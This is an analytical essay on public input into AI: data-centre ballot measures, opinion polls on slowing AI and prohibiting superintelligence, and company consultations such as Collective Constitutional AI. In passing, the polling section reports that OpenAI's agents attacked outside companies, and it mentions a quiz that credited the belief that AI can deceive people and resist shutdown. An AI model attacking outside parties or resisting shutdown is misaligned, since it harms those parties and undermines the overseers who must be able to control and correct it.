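Trenton, Ohio, put a 25-megawatt limit into its city charter with 80 per cent of the vote. WVXU's *Trenton votes to ban data centers* (2026) reports that the limit blocks a plan to annex land for a 1,000-megawatt Amazon data centre and puts in doubt a 250-megawatt one that the property company Prologis was already building. Prologis and the Ohio Chamber of Commerce helped to fund a campaign of advertisements and canvassing against the limit. The city had said that the data centres would pay for a year without its general property tax, cheaper YMCA memberships and millions of dollars for local schools.

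### Why Harwood voted the other way

Voters in Harwood, a town of fewer than a thousand people about ten miles from Fargo, rejected an amendment to the city charter that would have required an independent technical review of any large industrial project, more published information and at least one public hearing. The city would also have had to justify any approval in written findings backed by "substantial" evidence. The vote was 325 to 105, according to *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026). Voters were not asked whether they wanted a data centre, although newspapers around the world described Harwood as the one American town that had said yes to data centres.

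The amendment was prompted by the $3 billion AI data centre that Applied Digital was already building on the edge of town, though it would not have affected that project. Builders broke ground 21 days after the announcement, and Michael Swartz, a software engineer, then organised the petition. The mayor, Blake Hankey, had signed a non-disclosure agreement with the company. According to Digi24's *Singurul oraș din SUA care a spus „da” centrelor de date AI*, he told Business Insider that without the agreement the data centre would almost certainly have gone to Fargo, along with the taxes.

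Hankey called the amendment vague and said the reviews would be a financial burden for such a small city. A councilman feared that Applied Digital would ask to take its land out of Harwood. This would have been a serious loss, because the city expects about $1.65 million a year in property tax from the project, six times its 2024 total, according to Blueconomy's *Harwood, l’unica città americana che ha detto sì ai data center*.

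Swartz partly blamed the description of his measure that the town printed on the ballot. With that wording, "even I would've voted no," he said in The Straits Times' *US midterms*. He had lost and had a reason to complain, but his point is fair and applies to initiatives in general. When citizens force a vote, officials who oppose them can still write the description that most voters read.

### What the votes reveal about attitudes to AI

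Voters mostly talked about electricity bills. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports that Ohio's data centres use so much power that they are raising energy costs across the state, and that people who were already struggling wondered what they would have to cut next. Voters also complained of noise, pollution, water use and officials who kept projects secret. HPPR's *Data center backlash set to sway midterm elections* (2026) adds that people object to the loss of farmland, and that some activists oppose AI itself because it could take jobs, weaken people's ability to think or kill everyone.

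Some people who voted against data centres were voting against AI, but people's views on a local data centre did not always match their views on AI. Angela Huffman, who campaigned for a ban in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, said that she did not oppose AI in general but thought the industry had ignored local interests, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*. Mark Kerkvliet of Harwood said that he had no particular liking for data centres or AI, but he came to support the data centre there after the local electricity co-operative assured him that it would not raise bills.

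National exit polls had similar results. MeteoWeb's *Data center, l’America vota contro i colossi tecnologici* (2026) reports that 76 per cent of voters opposed a new data centre in their community and 57 per cent thought AI would do society more harm than good. If both figures describe the same voters, at least 19 per cent oppose a local data centre without thinking that AI will do more harm than good. Many voters hold both views, but one cannot tell from a town's vote how many of its residents do.

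A local vote would be a poor measure of views on AI development even if every voter had thought hard about the subject. A data centre's neighbours get all of its noise and perhaps some of the tax revenue. They get only a minute share of whatever good or harm the models do, and stopping one building barely changes that share. A resident who fears superintelligence and one who longs for it could therefore reasonably vote on the same local grounds. Safety evidence about frontier AI was also almost absent from these campaigns. Trenton's voters needed to know about megawatts and school budgets, which they could judge reasonably well.

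The votes tentatively suggest that many Americans will give up promised jobs and tax revenue when they distrust the people making the promise, and that they strongly object to learning about a project after officials have agreed to it. An AI company seeking public consent for a larger and riskier project would probably face the same objection.

### Whether local bans slow AI or move it

A ban in one town mostly moves a data centre somewhere else. Harwood's mayor believed he was competing with Fargo. Jessica Christopher, who wrote Ottawa's ordinance, suggested putting a 25-megawatt data centre in each of several neighbouring towns. Replacing the 1,000 megawatts that Amazon wanted at Trenton would take forty towns under that plan. This could cause a long delay, but the planned capacity would still exist eventually.

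Many bans together could have a greater effect by making new capacity slower and more expensive to build, but they do little to stop projects already under way. Ohio has more than 200 projects planned or under construction, and those with permits will largely go ahead because state law often protects approvals a developer already holds. According to National Law Review, existing data centres are becoming more valuable, and their owners may be able to charge higher rents. So if local bans slow anyone, they will probably slow smaller AI developers first and give an advantage to companies that secured computing power early.

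Developers cannot avoid a state ban by moving to the next town. New York has stopped new data centres above 50 megawatts for a year, and the governors-elect of Texas, Ohio and Kansas have all proposed some kind of moratorium. The campaign group Conserve Ohio missed the signature deadline for 2026 and now wants voters to add a 25-megawatt limit to the state constitution in 2027. By November it had about 150,000 signatures and would probably need more than 459,000, according to WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026). The requirement is a tenth of the votes cast for governor, so the high turnout that helped pass the local bans also raised the number of signatures needed to put the state ban on the ballot.

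Even if bans like these slowed AI, the effect would differ from Amodei's pacing, which is meant to gain time for safety work. A shortage of computing power slows careful developers as much as reckless ones, and it also slows safety research that needs large models. People who think any delay helps, because researchers and governments can use the time, may still welcome the shortage. But their argument depends on researchers and governments using the time well, which a limit on data centres' power use does not require.

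### California's chatbot initiatives

The California initiatives were about how chatbots interact with children. In October 2025, Governor Newsom vetoed a bill that would have kept many companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, away from minors. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that campaigns on children and technology, had backed the bill and responded to the veto by proposing an initiative with strict rules. OpenAI then filed a rival initiative.

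In January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their proposals, and OpenAI reportedly committed at least $10 million to the joint campaign. Common Sense Media gave up some of its original demands, reportedly including a right for families to sue. The joint measure never went to the voters. Instead, the legislature passed SB 1119, which requires child-safety audits for companion chatbots and became law in September.

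In California, an initiative can influence legislation without going to a vote, because its sponsors can withdraw it until it formally qualifies for the ballot. In 2018 a property developer, Alastair Mactaggart, had collected enough signatures for an initiative on data privacy. He withdrew the initiative after legislators passed a privacy law on the last day he could do so.

The threat of a ballot initiative works because a law passed that way is hard to undo. California's legislature cannot amend one without voters' approval unless the initiative allows it. A company that expects to lose therefore has good reason to accept a moderately strict ordinary law, which it can try to soften later. The sponsor also has reason to settle, because a campaign is expensive and might fail. OpenAI's rival filing had some value to the company even if it never passed, because two competing measures on the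 same subject might have confused voters enough that both failed.

Common Sense Media had wanted a law that the governor had refused, and the prospect of a popular vote brought OpenAI to negotiate. But the negotiations were between two private organisations, and the public's wishes counted only through their guesses about how people would vote. Swartz needed 40 signatures in Harwood and got 91 in three days, but a statewide initiative in California needs hundreds of thousands, and sponsors usually pay people to collect them. OpenAI could afford that more easily than almost any of its critics.

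### The case for direct votes, and the objections

The best argument for direct votes is that officials find them hard to ignore, whereas a citizens' assembly usually can't force officials to respond. Ottawa's commissioners did nothing about a petition but had to accept an election result. In Piqua, Ohio, voters banned data centres and also removed three city commissioners, including the mayor, who had approved a Meta project. Anthony Elmo of Good Jobs First, a group that tracks business subsidies, told HPPR before the election that politicians were "chasing the grassroots", and that some who had strongly supported data centres a year earlier had turned against them.

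The industry lost 40 of 41 votes, even though technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1, according to an estimate by the campaign group Data Center Resistance. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) repeats the estimate, but the group has an interest in a dramatic figure. If it is even roughly right, the money bought very little. Voters may have been hard to persuade because they could look at their own electricity bills and at the proposed site. They would have much less to check advertisements against in a vote on training runs or model safeguards, so spending could matter more there. It might also matter more in congressional races, where AI-funded political committees are active.

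A yes-or-no question also leaves out compromises that a legislature or an assembly could reach. A Harwood resident who wanted public hearings but thought the independent reviews too expensive could not vote for the hearings alone. Adding a third option can help, though in Sweden's nuclear referendum parties split one policy into two options.

The most serious objection to using ballot votes for AI may be that the resulting laws are hard to change. Ottawa's commissioners cannot adjust the 25-megawatt limit before 2036 without another popular vote, even if cleaner or quieter data centres make it pointless. That may be tolerable for a small city and a building that will stand for decades. But a statewide initiative that limited the computing power used in training could be out of date within a year or two, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount. Sponsors can reduce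 the problem by including a review date, or by letting legislators amend the law by a large majority as long as they keep to its purpose. Both options return some of the decision to the representatives the initiative was meant to bypass.

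## Polls on slowing AI and the call to prohibit superintelligence

No electorate has voted on how fast companies should develop AI, so claims about what the public wants rest mostly on opinion polls. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, launched the Statement on Superintelligence alongside a survey in which most Americans seemed to agree with the Statement.

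### Two conditions, and nobody to certify them

The one-sentence Statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to last at least until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) names early signatories as different as the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Steve Bannon, an ally of Donald Trump. By June 2026, the Future of Life Institute's list showed 134,015 signatures.

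The scientific condition is hard to meet because scientists would have to agree on how a system that nobody has built will behave, using theory and tests of weaker models. If they remained divided, the prohibition would stay. The Statement does not specify whose agreement counts, and many of the people who know frontier models best work for the companies that want to build superintelligence. An international panel like the one that assesses climate research could report how far experts agree, but governments would still have to decide whether that was enough to lift the prohibition.

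They would also need a more precise definition of what they were prohibiting. Hardin defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at "most cognitive tasks", while the Statement's preamble, reprinted in Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, refers to "essentially all" such tasks. A developer's AI might meet the first definition years before the second.

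The condition of public buy-in is even vaguer. A government could test for it with a poll, a referendum, a vote in parliament or a citizens' assembly, and these could produce different results. It is also unclear which public has to agree, since the risk is worldwide but the survey covered only Americans.

The prohibition would remain unless both conditions were met. If scientists were satisfied but the public still objected, it would stay in place, much as the Swiss ban on growing GM crops did, and public enthusiasm could not make up for missing safety evidence. Meeting both conditions would not oblige a government to lift the ban, because the Statement only rules out lifting it earlier. The Statement also has no provision for restoring the ban if opinion changed, and restoring it might be impossible once superintelligence existed.

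Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed, told Hardin that this was not a ban "in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. His description fits the first condition, but under the second, a system that met every safety requirement could still be illegal.

### The survey behind the 64 per cent

The firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults online for the institute from 29 September to 5 October 2025. According to its report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI", which would far exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The description mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks". It also said that many AI researchers believe such systems could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, which may have alarmed some respondents.

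Thirty per cent then answered that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. Another 34 per cent would allow it only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Campaigners quote the combined figure of 64 per cent. Bryson Gillette classed 16 per cent as ambiguous and another 16 per cent as "bought in", meaning they wanted development to proceed through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.

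The institute's summaries go further than these answers. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports 5 per cent support for the status quo, but counts only people who wanted development "as quickly as possible". Normal business processes arguably describe the status quo better, and including people who chose that answer raises support to 16 per cent. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, claimed that 95 per cent of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence, a figure that counts everyone who was undecided or content with normal business as an opponent. Zvi repeats the 64 per cent figure as agreement with the Statement, but nearly half of that group wanted a permanent ban, and the survey did not ask whether public support should be a condition.

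Some respondents may also have misread the questions. When Bryson Gillette asked people to rate reasons not to develop superhuman AI, 23 per cent called the potential extinction of humanity a bad reason. A few may have meant it, but others probably marked "bad" because they were rating extinction itself.

The survey did find that people who knew more about AI were more cautious. Among people who scored well in a quiz on what AI can already do, 72 per cent did not support superhuman AI, compared with 49 per cent of low scorers. But the quiz gave credit for believing that AI can already deceive people and resist being shut down, which gave people who were worried about AI an advantage. People who claimed advanced or expert knowledge were unusually enthusiastic, with 46 per cent supporting unrestricted development.

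Even after these corrections, people who wanted to hold back superhuman AI outnumbered those who supported it by four to one. Imprecise wording is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Later that month, a University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey of 2,519 adults about AI in general found "mixed views", with the public seeing both risks and benefits. The two results are compatible, since someone can like chatbots and still not want superhuman AI.

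### What Americans said about pace in 2026

News organisations and independent researchers have mostly asked about AI in general. The table draws on Fox News, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, and Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026).

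| Pollster | Sample | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | Registered voters, January | Pace at which the US is taking up AI | About 60% too quick, 30% right, 6% too slow |
| Pew Research Center | US adults, 17–23 February | Pace at which AI is advancing | 63% too quick, 19% about right, 2% too slow, 16% not sure |
| Economist/YouGov, in Tech Newsday | Americans, May | Pace of AI development | 71% too fast |
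| Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times | 1,277 US adults, to 20 September | Whether slowing AI development would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad, the rest unsure or no answer |
| AP-NORC, in Labow | 2,140 US adults, 24–28 September | Pace of AI development in the US | 64% too fast, about a quarter right, 8% too slow |

The February and late September results are almost the same, even though between the two polls OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies and the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. So the public's wish for caution does not seem to have been a brief reaction to the news.

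Most respondents in two US polls also thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. When Quinnipiac University (2026) asked in March whether the government "is doing enough to regulate the use of AI, or not", 74 per cent said it was not, up from 69 per cent a year earlier. In a survey of 1,330 adults by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 65 per cent thought the government had done too little, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans.

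Attitudes do change over longer periods. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' views of AI had become more favourable for two years before becoming less favourable in 2026, especially among young adults. But unease about very capable AI predates ChatGPT. GovAI (2019), a research centre on AI governance, found in a survey that Americans were divided over developing roughly this kind of AI and expected it to do more harm than good.

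### How wording changes the answers

Two Fox News polls show how much the choice of answers matters. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports on a December poll that offered two answers. Eight in ten voters chose a careful approach that would manage the risks, and two in ten chose rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. In January, when voters could also answer that the pace was about right, six in ten said it was too fast. If opinion did not change between the polls, at least a quarter of the voters who favoured a careful approach did not think the current pace was too fast.

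The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) used a similar method in February, asking 1,004 likely voters to choose between pairs of opposing statements. Voters preferred human control to speed by eight to one, and 69 per cent wanted to prohibit superintelligence until someone proves it safe, according to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Forced choices tend to produce large majorities because they offer no middle option to people with weak preferences.

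These comparisons are rough because the polls differed in more than one way. A better test is a split-sample experiment, in which the pollster randomly divides one sample and gives each part a different wording, so any large difference in the answers must come from the wording. In an experiment Donald Rugg reported in 1941, far more Americans would "not allow" speeches against democracy than would "forbid" them, although the two amount to the same policy. People who draft questions about prohibiting superintelligence should expect a similar effect.

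Question wording seems to have a moderate effect on polls about AI when the question is reasonably fair. In 2023 YouGov asked about a pause in AI research in several ways and found support of 58 to 61 per cent. Another survey, with a more neutral question, found 51 per cent in favour and 25 per cent against. The wording may explain the smaller majority, but supporters still outnumbered opponents by two to one.

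The rival polls on SB 1047, the California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most expensive models, were much less fair. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, described a law that would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophes, and most voters supported it. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, described a new state agency, huge fines for small start-ups and jobs leaving the state, and more voters opposed the bill than supported it.

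Most Californians had probably never heard of SB 1047, so respondents relied almost entirely on the pollster's description. The institute's description left out the costs. The Chamber's was more misleading, because few small start-ups spend $100 million training a model. The results could have helped someone plan an advertising campaign, but they didn't show Governor Newsom what Californians would have thought after hearing both sides.

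### A wish for caution without a chosen strategy

Bryson Gillette also asked people to rate several approaches to AI development separately. Seventy-three per cent supported slow, heavily regulated development, and 64 per cent supported an immediate pause until someone proves the technology safe. At least 37 per cent must therefore have supported both. Advocates of either approach can cite the survey, but it does not show which strategy people would choose if they had to pick one.

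Some of that 37 per cent may have regarded a pause as the first step towards slow development, and others may have agreed with whatever sounded responsible. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many people who answer polls have no settled opinion on the subject, and that their answers change almost at random when they are asked again. AI policy is probably such a subject, because people who don't expect AI to affect them much have little reason to work out a position on training runs. In a poll from late May by YouGov (2026), only 19 per cent of Americans expected AI to affect their lives a great deal, while 38 per cent said a little or not at all.

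Respondents to these polls also rarely have to weigh caution against its drawbacks. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's June survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that 86 per cent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. It is hard to think of a reason to refuse one if it has no drawbacks. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), in the Los Angeles Times, reports that about eight in ten adults called human control of AI highly important, about half said the same of innovation, and slightly fewer said so of competition with China. But respondents could call all three important, and they did not have to decide, for example, how long they would wait for a new cancer drug in return for a given reduction in risk.

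The Reuters/Ipsos poll asked people to choose between safety and leadership, and they preferred safe and responsible development to staying ahead of the world by 73 per cent to 23. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, however, reports a September poll in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but very few wanted to stop it, and most also wanted to develop AI faster than China. The United States can slow down and still develop AI faster than China only if China slows down too. This may be an argument for an international agreement, though few respondents probably had one in mind.

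People are also unsure whom to trust to regulate AI. Steven Kull of the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation concluded from a 2025 survey that Americans are wary of government regulation but warier of unconstrained AI. In the January Fox News poll, 63 per cent lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. Labow reports that 39 per cent trust neither party to handle AI well.

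That may change as the parties take clearer positions. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* describes Annenberg data in which 24 per cent thought Kamala Harris and Donald Trump would have handled AI about equally well, while 7 per cent thought the same about immigration. Many voters, then, did not yet judge the issue by party loyalty. By September, though, 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. In 1980, Swedish parties brought their supporters' views on nuclear power into agreement with their own within six months, and American parties might do the same on AI.

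Politicians who want stricter rules than the White House accord can reasonably say that the public supports them, though not that it prefers pacing to a pause, or a pause to prohibition.

### Elected representatives who support a prohibition

Few legislators have endorsed a prohibition. In the United States, Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders have their bill to outlaw superintelligent AI. In Canada, the campaign group ControlAI is asking the government to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime that would prohibit it. As of June 2026, ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* named these members of parliament as supporters:

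- Judy Sgro, Jonathan Wilkinson and Steven Guilbeault, all Liberals;
- William Stevenson, Joël Godin, Cathay Wagantall and Arnold Viersen, all Conservatives;
- Simon-Pierre Savard-Tremblay, an independent;
- Martin Champoux, on behalf of all the MPs of the Bloc Québécois.

It also named four senators, whom Canadian voters do not elect. AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI* counts more than 30 MPs and senators at the launch. The MPs come from an impressive range of parties but are a small share of the 343 members of the House of Commons.

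ControlAI's British campaign is larger, but its *Campaign Statement* calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems and does not mention a prohibition. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (2026) counted 125 parliamentarians who supported the statement by 5 May, about a quarter of them from the devolved legislatures and nearly half of the rest from the unelected House of Lords. ControlAI won their support in more than 160 meetings, mostly by contacting politicians it did not know, so their support is better evidence that the group's arguments persuade politicians than that voters were demanding action. ControlAI's German page lists one supporter, Matthias David Mieves, and its text still calls on Canada to negotiate.

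### Whether the public should have a veto

If scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, a public veto could look like legally enforced superstition. Supporters of the Statement reply that safety is only one of the issues. Hardin's announcement also lists economic displacement, lost freedoms and the erosion of human dignity. In the institute's survey, 65 per cent considered the concentration of power among its creators a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. A perfectly controllable system could concentrate power further, because its owner would control it. Dahl's argument about nuclear weapons implies that scientists have no special standing to accept this concentration of power on everyone's behalf.

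A veto could also delay cures, and 58 per cent of respondents accepted that ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to build superhuman AI. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, answers that people want powerful AI tools for medicine and science, and that companies can build those without trying to replace humans. If such tools could find most of the same cures without superhuman AI, the veto would do little to delay them, but nobody knows yet whether they can.

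An American veto would not bind other countries, such as China. *The Perpetual Technological Cage* explains that its author signed the Statement because, without a global consensus, everyone would share the risks of superintelligence but not the benefits. To address this problem, ControlAI proposes an international prohibition with verification. But the Statement's second condition, strong public buy-in, would be hard to establish in countries where people cannot safely contradict their government, so applying it worldwide might in practice give governments a veto.

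Opponents can also argue that the public's opinions are weakly held. If a poll could lift the ban, companies would have good reason to spend heavily on reassuring people, and campaigners on frightening them. Supporters could respond by setting the question and the threshold in advance and polling people who had studied the evidence, as South Korea did with its reactors. They can also point out that the alternative leaves the decision to company executives. "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK," Aguirre said. But a critic who would rather leave the decision to Congress can accept his complaint and still reject a separate public veto.

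The veto might be less of an obstacle than either side expects. If scientists confirmed that superintelligence was safe, and this satisfied everyone in the institute's survey who had asked for confirmation, that 34 per cent would join the 16 per cent already bought in, making 50 per cent. Winning over the whole ambiguous group would raise the total to 66 per cent. Some of these people would probably find new objections when the time came, as many Swedes did when their first reactors were due to close. On these figures, though, public buy-in might meet a requirement of 50 per cent but would not meet one of 70 per cent, so the veto's effect depends heavily on what "strong" means.

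## Public input into the rules that AI companies give their models

Opinion polls can cover any question about AI, but nobody has to act on the answers. AI companies have asked the public a narrower question, how their products should behave, and could put the answers into effect within months. The most thorough attempt, a 2023 experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, used the results of a public vote to train a model.

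### From 1,127 statements to a constitution

Anthropic trains its models partly by a method called Constitutional AI. Its staff write a constitution, which in 2023 was a list of principles that drew on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. A grader model compares two possible responses to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle. Training then makes the main model more likely to give responses like it. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into technology, wanted to see what would happen if the public supplied the principles.

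*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how a survey firm recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population in age, gender, income and region, but not race, which the firm's tools did not cover. The organisers accepted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. In pilots without this filter, participants were confused and submitted off-topic statements. The filter made the answers more usable but excluded people who have taken no interest in AI and will still live with it.

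Participants used Polis, an open-source program that shows short statements one at a time and asks people to agree, disagree or pass. After voting 30 times, they could add their own statements. The organisers supplied 21 examples to start with, seven of which came from Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements by itself and kept only 275. Most of its reasons for removing statements were uncontroversial, such as duplication, nonsense and abuse. But *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's own account, says that moderators also removed statements that were technically infeasible or about the product's capabilities rather than its values. One rejected statement would have kept AI away from people with criminal records. Whatever its merits, that statement was about who may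 use a powerful system, which is surely a question of values.

The researchers then ranked the statements by how much support they had across different groups of voters. They kept enough statements to supply 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's constitution, because they feared that training might fail on a text of a very different length. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

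About half of the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour than forbade bad behaviour.

### How Polis finds groups and agreement

The developers of Polis explain its calculations in a paper from 2021, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues' *Polis*. There are four main steps:

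1. Polis makes a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. It records agreement as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Where someone never saw a statement, it fills the gap with the average vote on that statement.
2. It turns the table into a two-dimensional map by principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which people's votes differ most. People who vote alike end up close together.
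3. It sorts the people on the map into groups by k-means clustering, which assigns each person to the nearest group centre and moves the centres until they settle. It tries two, three, four and five groups and keeps the number that separates people most cleanly.
4. For each statement, it estimates the share of each group that agrees, then multiplies the shares together. The result is the statement's group-aware consensus, a score between 0 and 1.

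Polis divided the Americans in the experiment into two groups, one with about two-thirds of them and the other with about one-third. If 95 per cent of the larger group and 40 per cent of the smaller group agreed with a statement, about 76 per cent of all participants would agree with it. Its score, however, would be 0.38. A statement that 85 per cent of each group agreed with would score 0.72, almost exactly the cut-off for the public's constitution.

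*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this kind of process is a form of majority rule. The multiplication partly answers this, since a large group cannot simply outvote a smaller one. But it protects only minorities that Polis identifies as groups. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) warns that clustering can put people in a group whose centre is far from their views. If a religious minority of 3 per cent were spread across both groups, a statement's score could fall only slightly even if all its members rejected it.

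The groups also depend on how the software works. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) studied 119 Polis conversations and pointed out that the program always splits participants into at least two groups, however united they are. Three-quarters of the 114 conversations with a reported number of groups had two. So the two groups in Anthropic's experiment do not show that Americans belong to two camps on AI. Gelauff also recalculated the groups from the final votes in 112 conversations and got a different number of groups in 42. Splitting the same people into three groups could change which statements score highest, and therefore what goes into a constitution.

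Huang and colleagues found a high level of agreement and suggested that public participation in AI might overcome party divisions. I would discount this considerably.

In Gelauff's collection, 82 per cent of the statements with at least ten votes drew more agreement than disagreement, so high agreement is normal on Polis whatever the subject. It is also easy to agree that a chatbot should be respectful. Where the two groups disagreed, for example over whether AI should put the common good above individual rights, the constitution included neither side's statement. Participants also did not say which principle should take priority when two conflict, and the researchers left that to the model. If the public is divided over pausing AI, a method that keeps only what both sides accept will not produce an answer.

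### The effects on the trained models

Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. They were almost equally capable. The model with the public's constitution scored 72.3 per cent on a test of general knowledge and 85.6 per cent on school mathematics, compared with 72.4 and 85.2 per cent for the model with Anthropic's.

People who compared the models' responses found them about equally helpful. Huang and colleagues report that the model with Anthropic's constitution led by 22 points on harmlessness, which corresponds to winning about 53 comparisons in 100. This lead was only just statistically significant. Their table labels the same score "harmfulness", so the direction of the difference is not quite certain.

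The clearest difference was in social bias. The researchers tested this with questions that don't give enough information to answer them, to see whether a model relies on stereotypes. The model with the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine categories, including disability, though Anthropic called the difference small.

On political questions, its answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans, both conservative and liberal. The researchers think this was because it declined to give an opinion more often. People may want a chatbot to withhold opinions, so a model can follow the public's wishes without giving answers that match the public's views.

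In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore cites the experiment as evidence that public input can make a model better. The evidence is fairly weak, because the experiment compared two texts, and an Anthropic employee could have written the same sentence about disability. The researchers also had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows a particular principle.

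These were small models from 2023, and their scores are very weak evidence about today's frontier models. The experiment's lasting result is that a company can train a model on the results of a public vote, though not easily. One early version of the model replied to "hey" by apologising for its previous responses. Anthropic's staff doubted that they could have trained the model without close help from the method's inventors, so an independent public body would probably need the company's co-operation.

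According to its March 2024 model card for the Claude 3 models, Anthropic adopted one principle from the research, on respect for disability rights. It did not replace Claude's constitution with the public's.

### What the other consultations changed

Other consultations have differed in who took part and what participants did. The table draws on Landemore, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* and Siu's *Let the Public Govern AI* (2025).

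| Consultation | Participants | Task | Known effect on the company's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI, 2023 | Ten teams, from nearly 1,000 applicants | Build prototypes for collecting public views | None directly |
| OpenAI's collective alignment, 2025 | About 1,000 people living in 19 countries | Rank four responses to each prompt and give reasons | Some changes to its Model Spec |
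| Meta's Community Forum with Stanford, October 2024 | About 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey | Discuss 19 proposals about AI agents | None reported by Stanford |
| Stanford's cross-company forum, planned for autumn 2025 | Members of the public; companies include Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal | Discuss how companies should develop AI agents | None known |
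| Anthropic's interviews, 2025 | Nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries | Tell an AI interviewer how they use AI and what they hope for | None known |

OpenAI's 2025 project has the best-documented effect. Participants ranked responses to prompts on sensitive subjects without reading the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI had a model rank the same responses according to the Spec. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80 per cent of the time, and most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

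The 80 per cent figure may overstate how well the Spec matches participants' views. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had earlier been trained on data about human preferences, so some of its agreement with participants may come from that training rather than from the Spec. The company also chose the prompts.

OpenAI then adopted some of the changes that the rankings suggested, including one to its guidelines on political content, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). It declined proposals to allow more tailored political content and erotica, according to a vendor's summary, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025). Staff considered risks that participants could not see from single conversations, such as the risk that a permissive rule would enable mass manipulation.

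That is a good reason not to adopt every popular proposal, because a person's preference between two responses is not evidence about what happens when millions of people use a model. But OpenAI was judging the safety of its own product, and it did not check with participants that the final wording reflected their views. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that public feedback has led to many changes and that a broad set of the company's own stakeholders approves the final updates.

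Landemore, who advised OpenAI on the 2023 grants, says the programme fell far short of what the company's reach could support, though the grants helped lead to the collective alignment work.

Meta's forums were deliberative polls, which gave participants more chance to learn than Polis or OpenAI's ranking exercise. In October 2024, a control group of about 1,000 people answered the same surveys without deliberating. Forum participants generally wanted AI agents to be open about what they were doing and to let users decide whether the agents remembered their past behaviour.

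Participants also became keener on AI. In Turkey, the share who had used it rose from nearly 70 per cent to 84 per cent. They may simply have learned what the tools could do, but Meta can benefit from such a forum even if it changes none of its rules. Siu, who helps to run Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, similarly expected the cross-company forum to help companies build trust with users.

Anthropic's interviews reached far more people, but all of them already used Claude, so interviewing another 80,000 users would not show what people who avoid AI think. Participants also talked only to an AI interviewer, so they did not hear one another's objections.

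### The question that companies left out

All of these consultations assumed that companies would build the models. In 2023, Anthropic invited people to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants could help decide how politely the models would speak, but not whether Anthropic should stop training more powerful ones. Huang and colleagues acknowledged that their process did not cover organisational or governance decisions, and that it could do harm by distracting people from those decisions.

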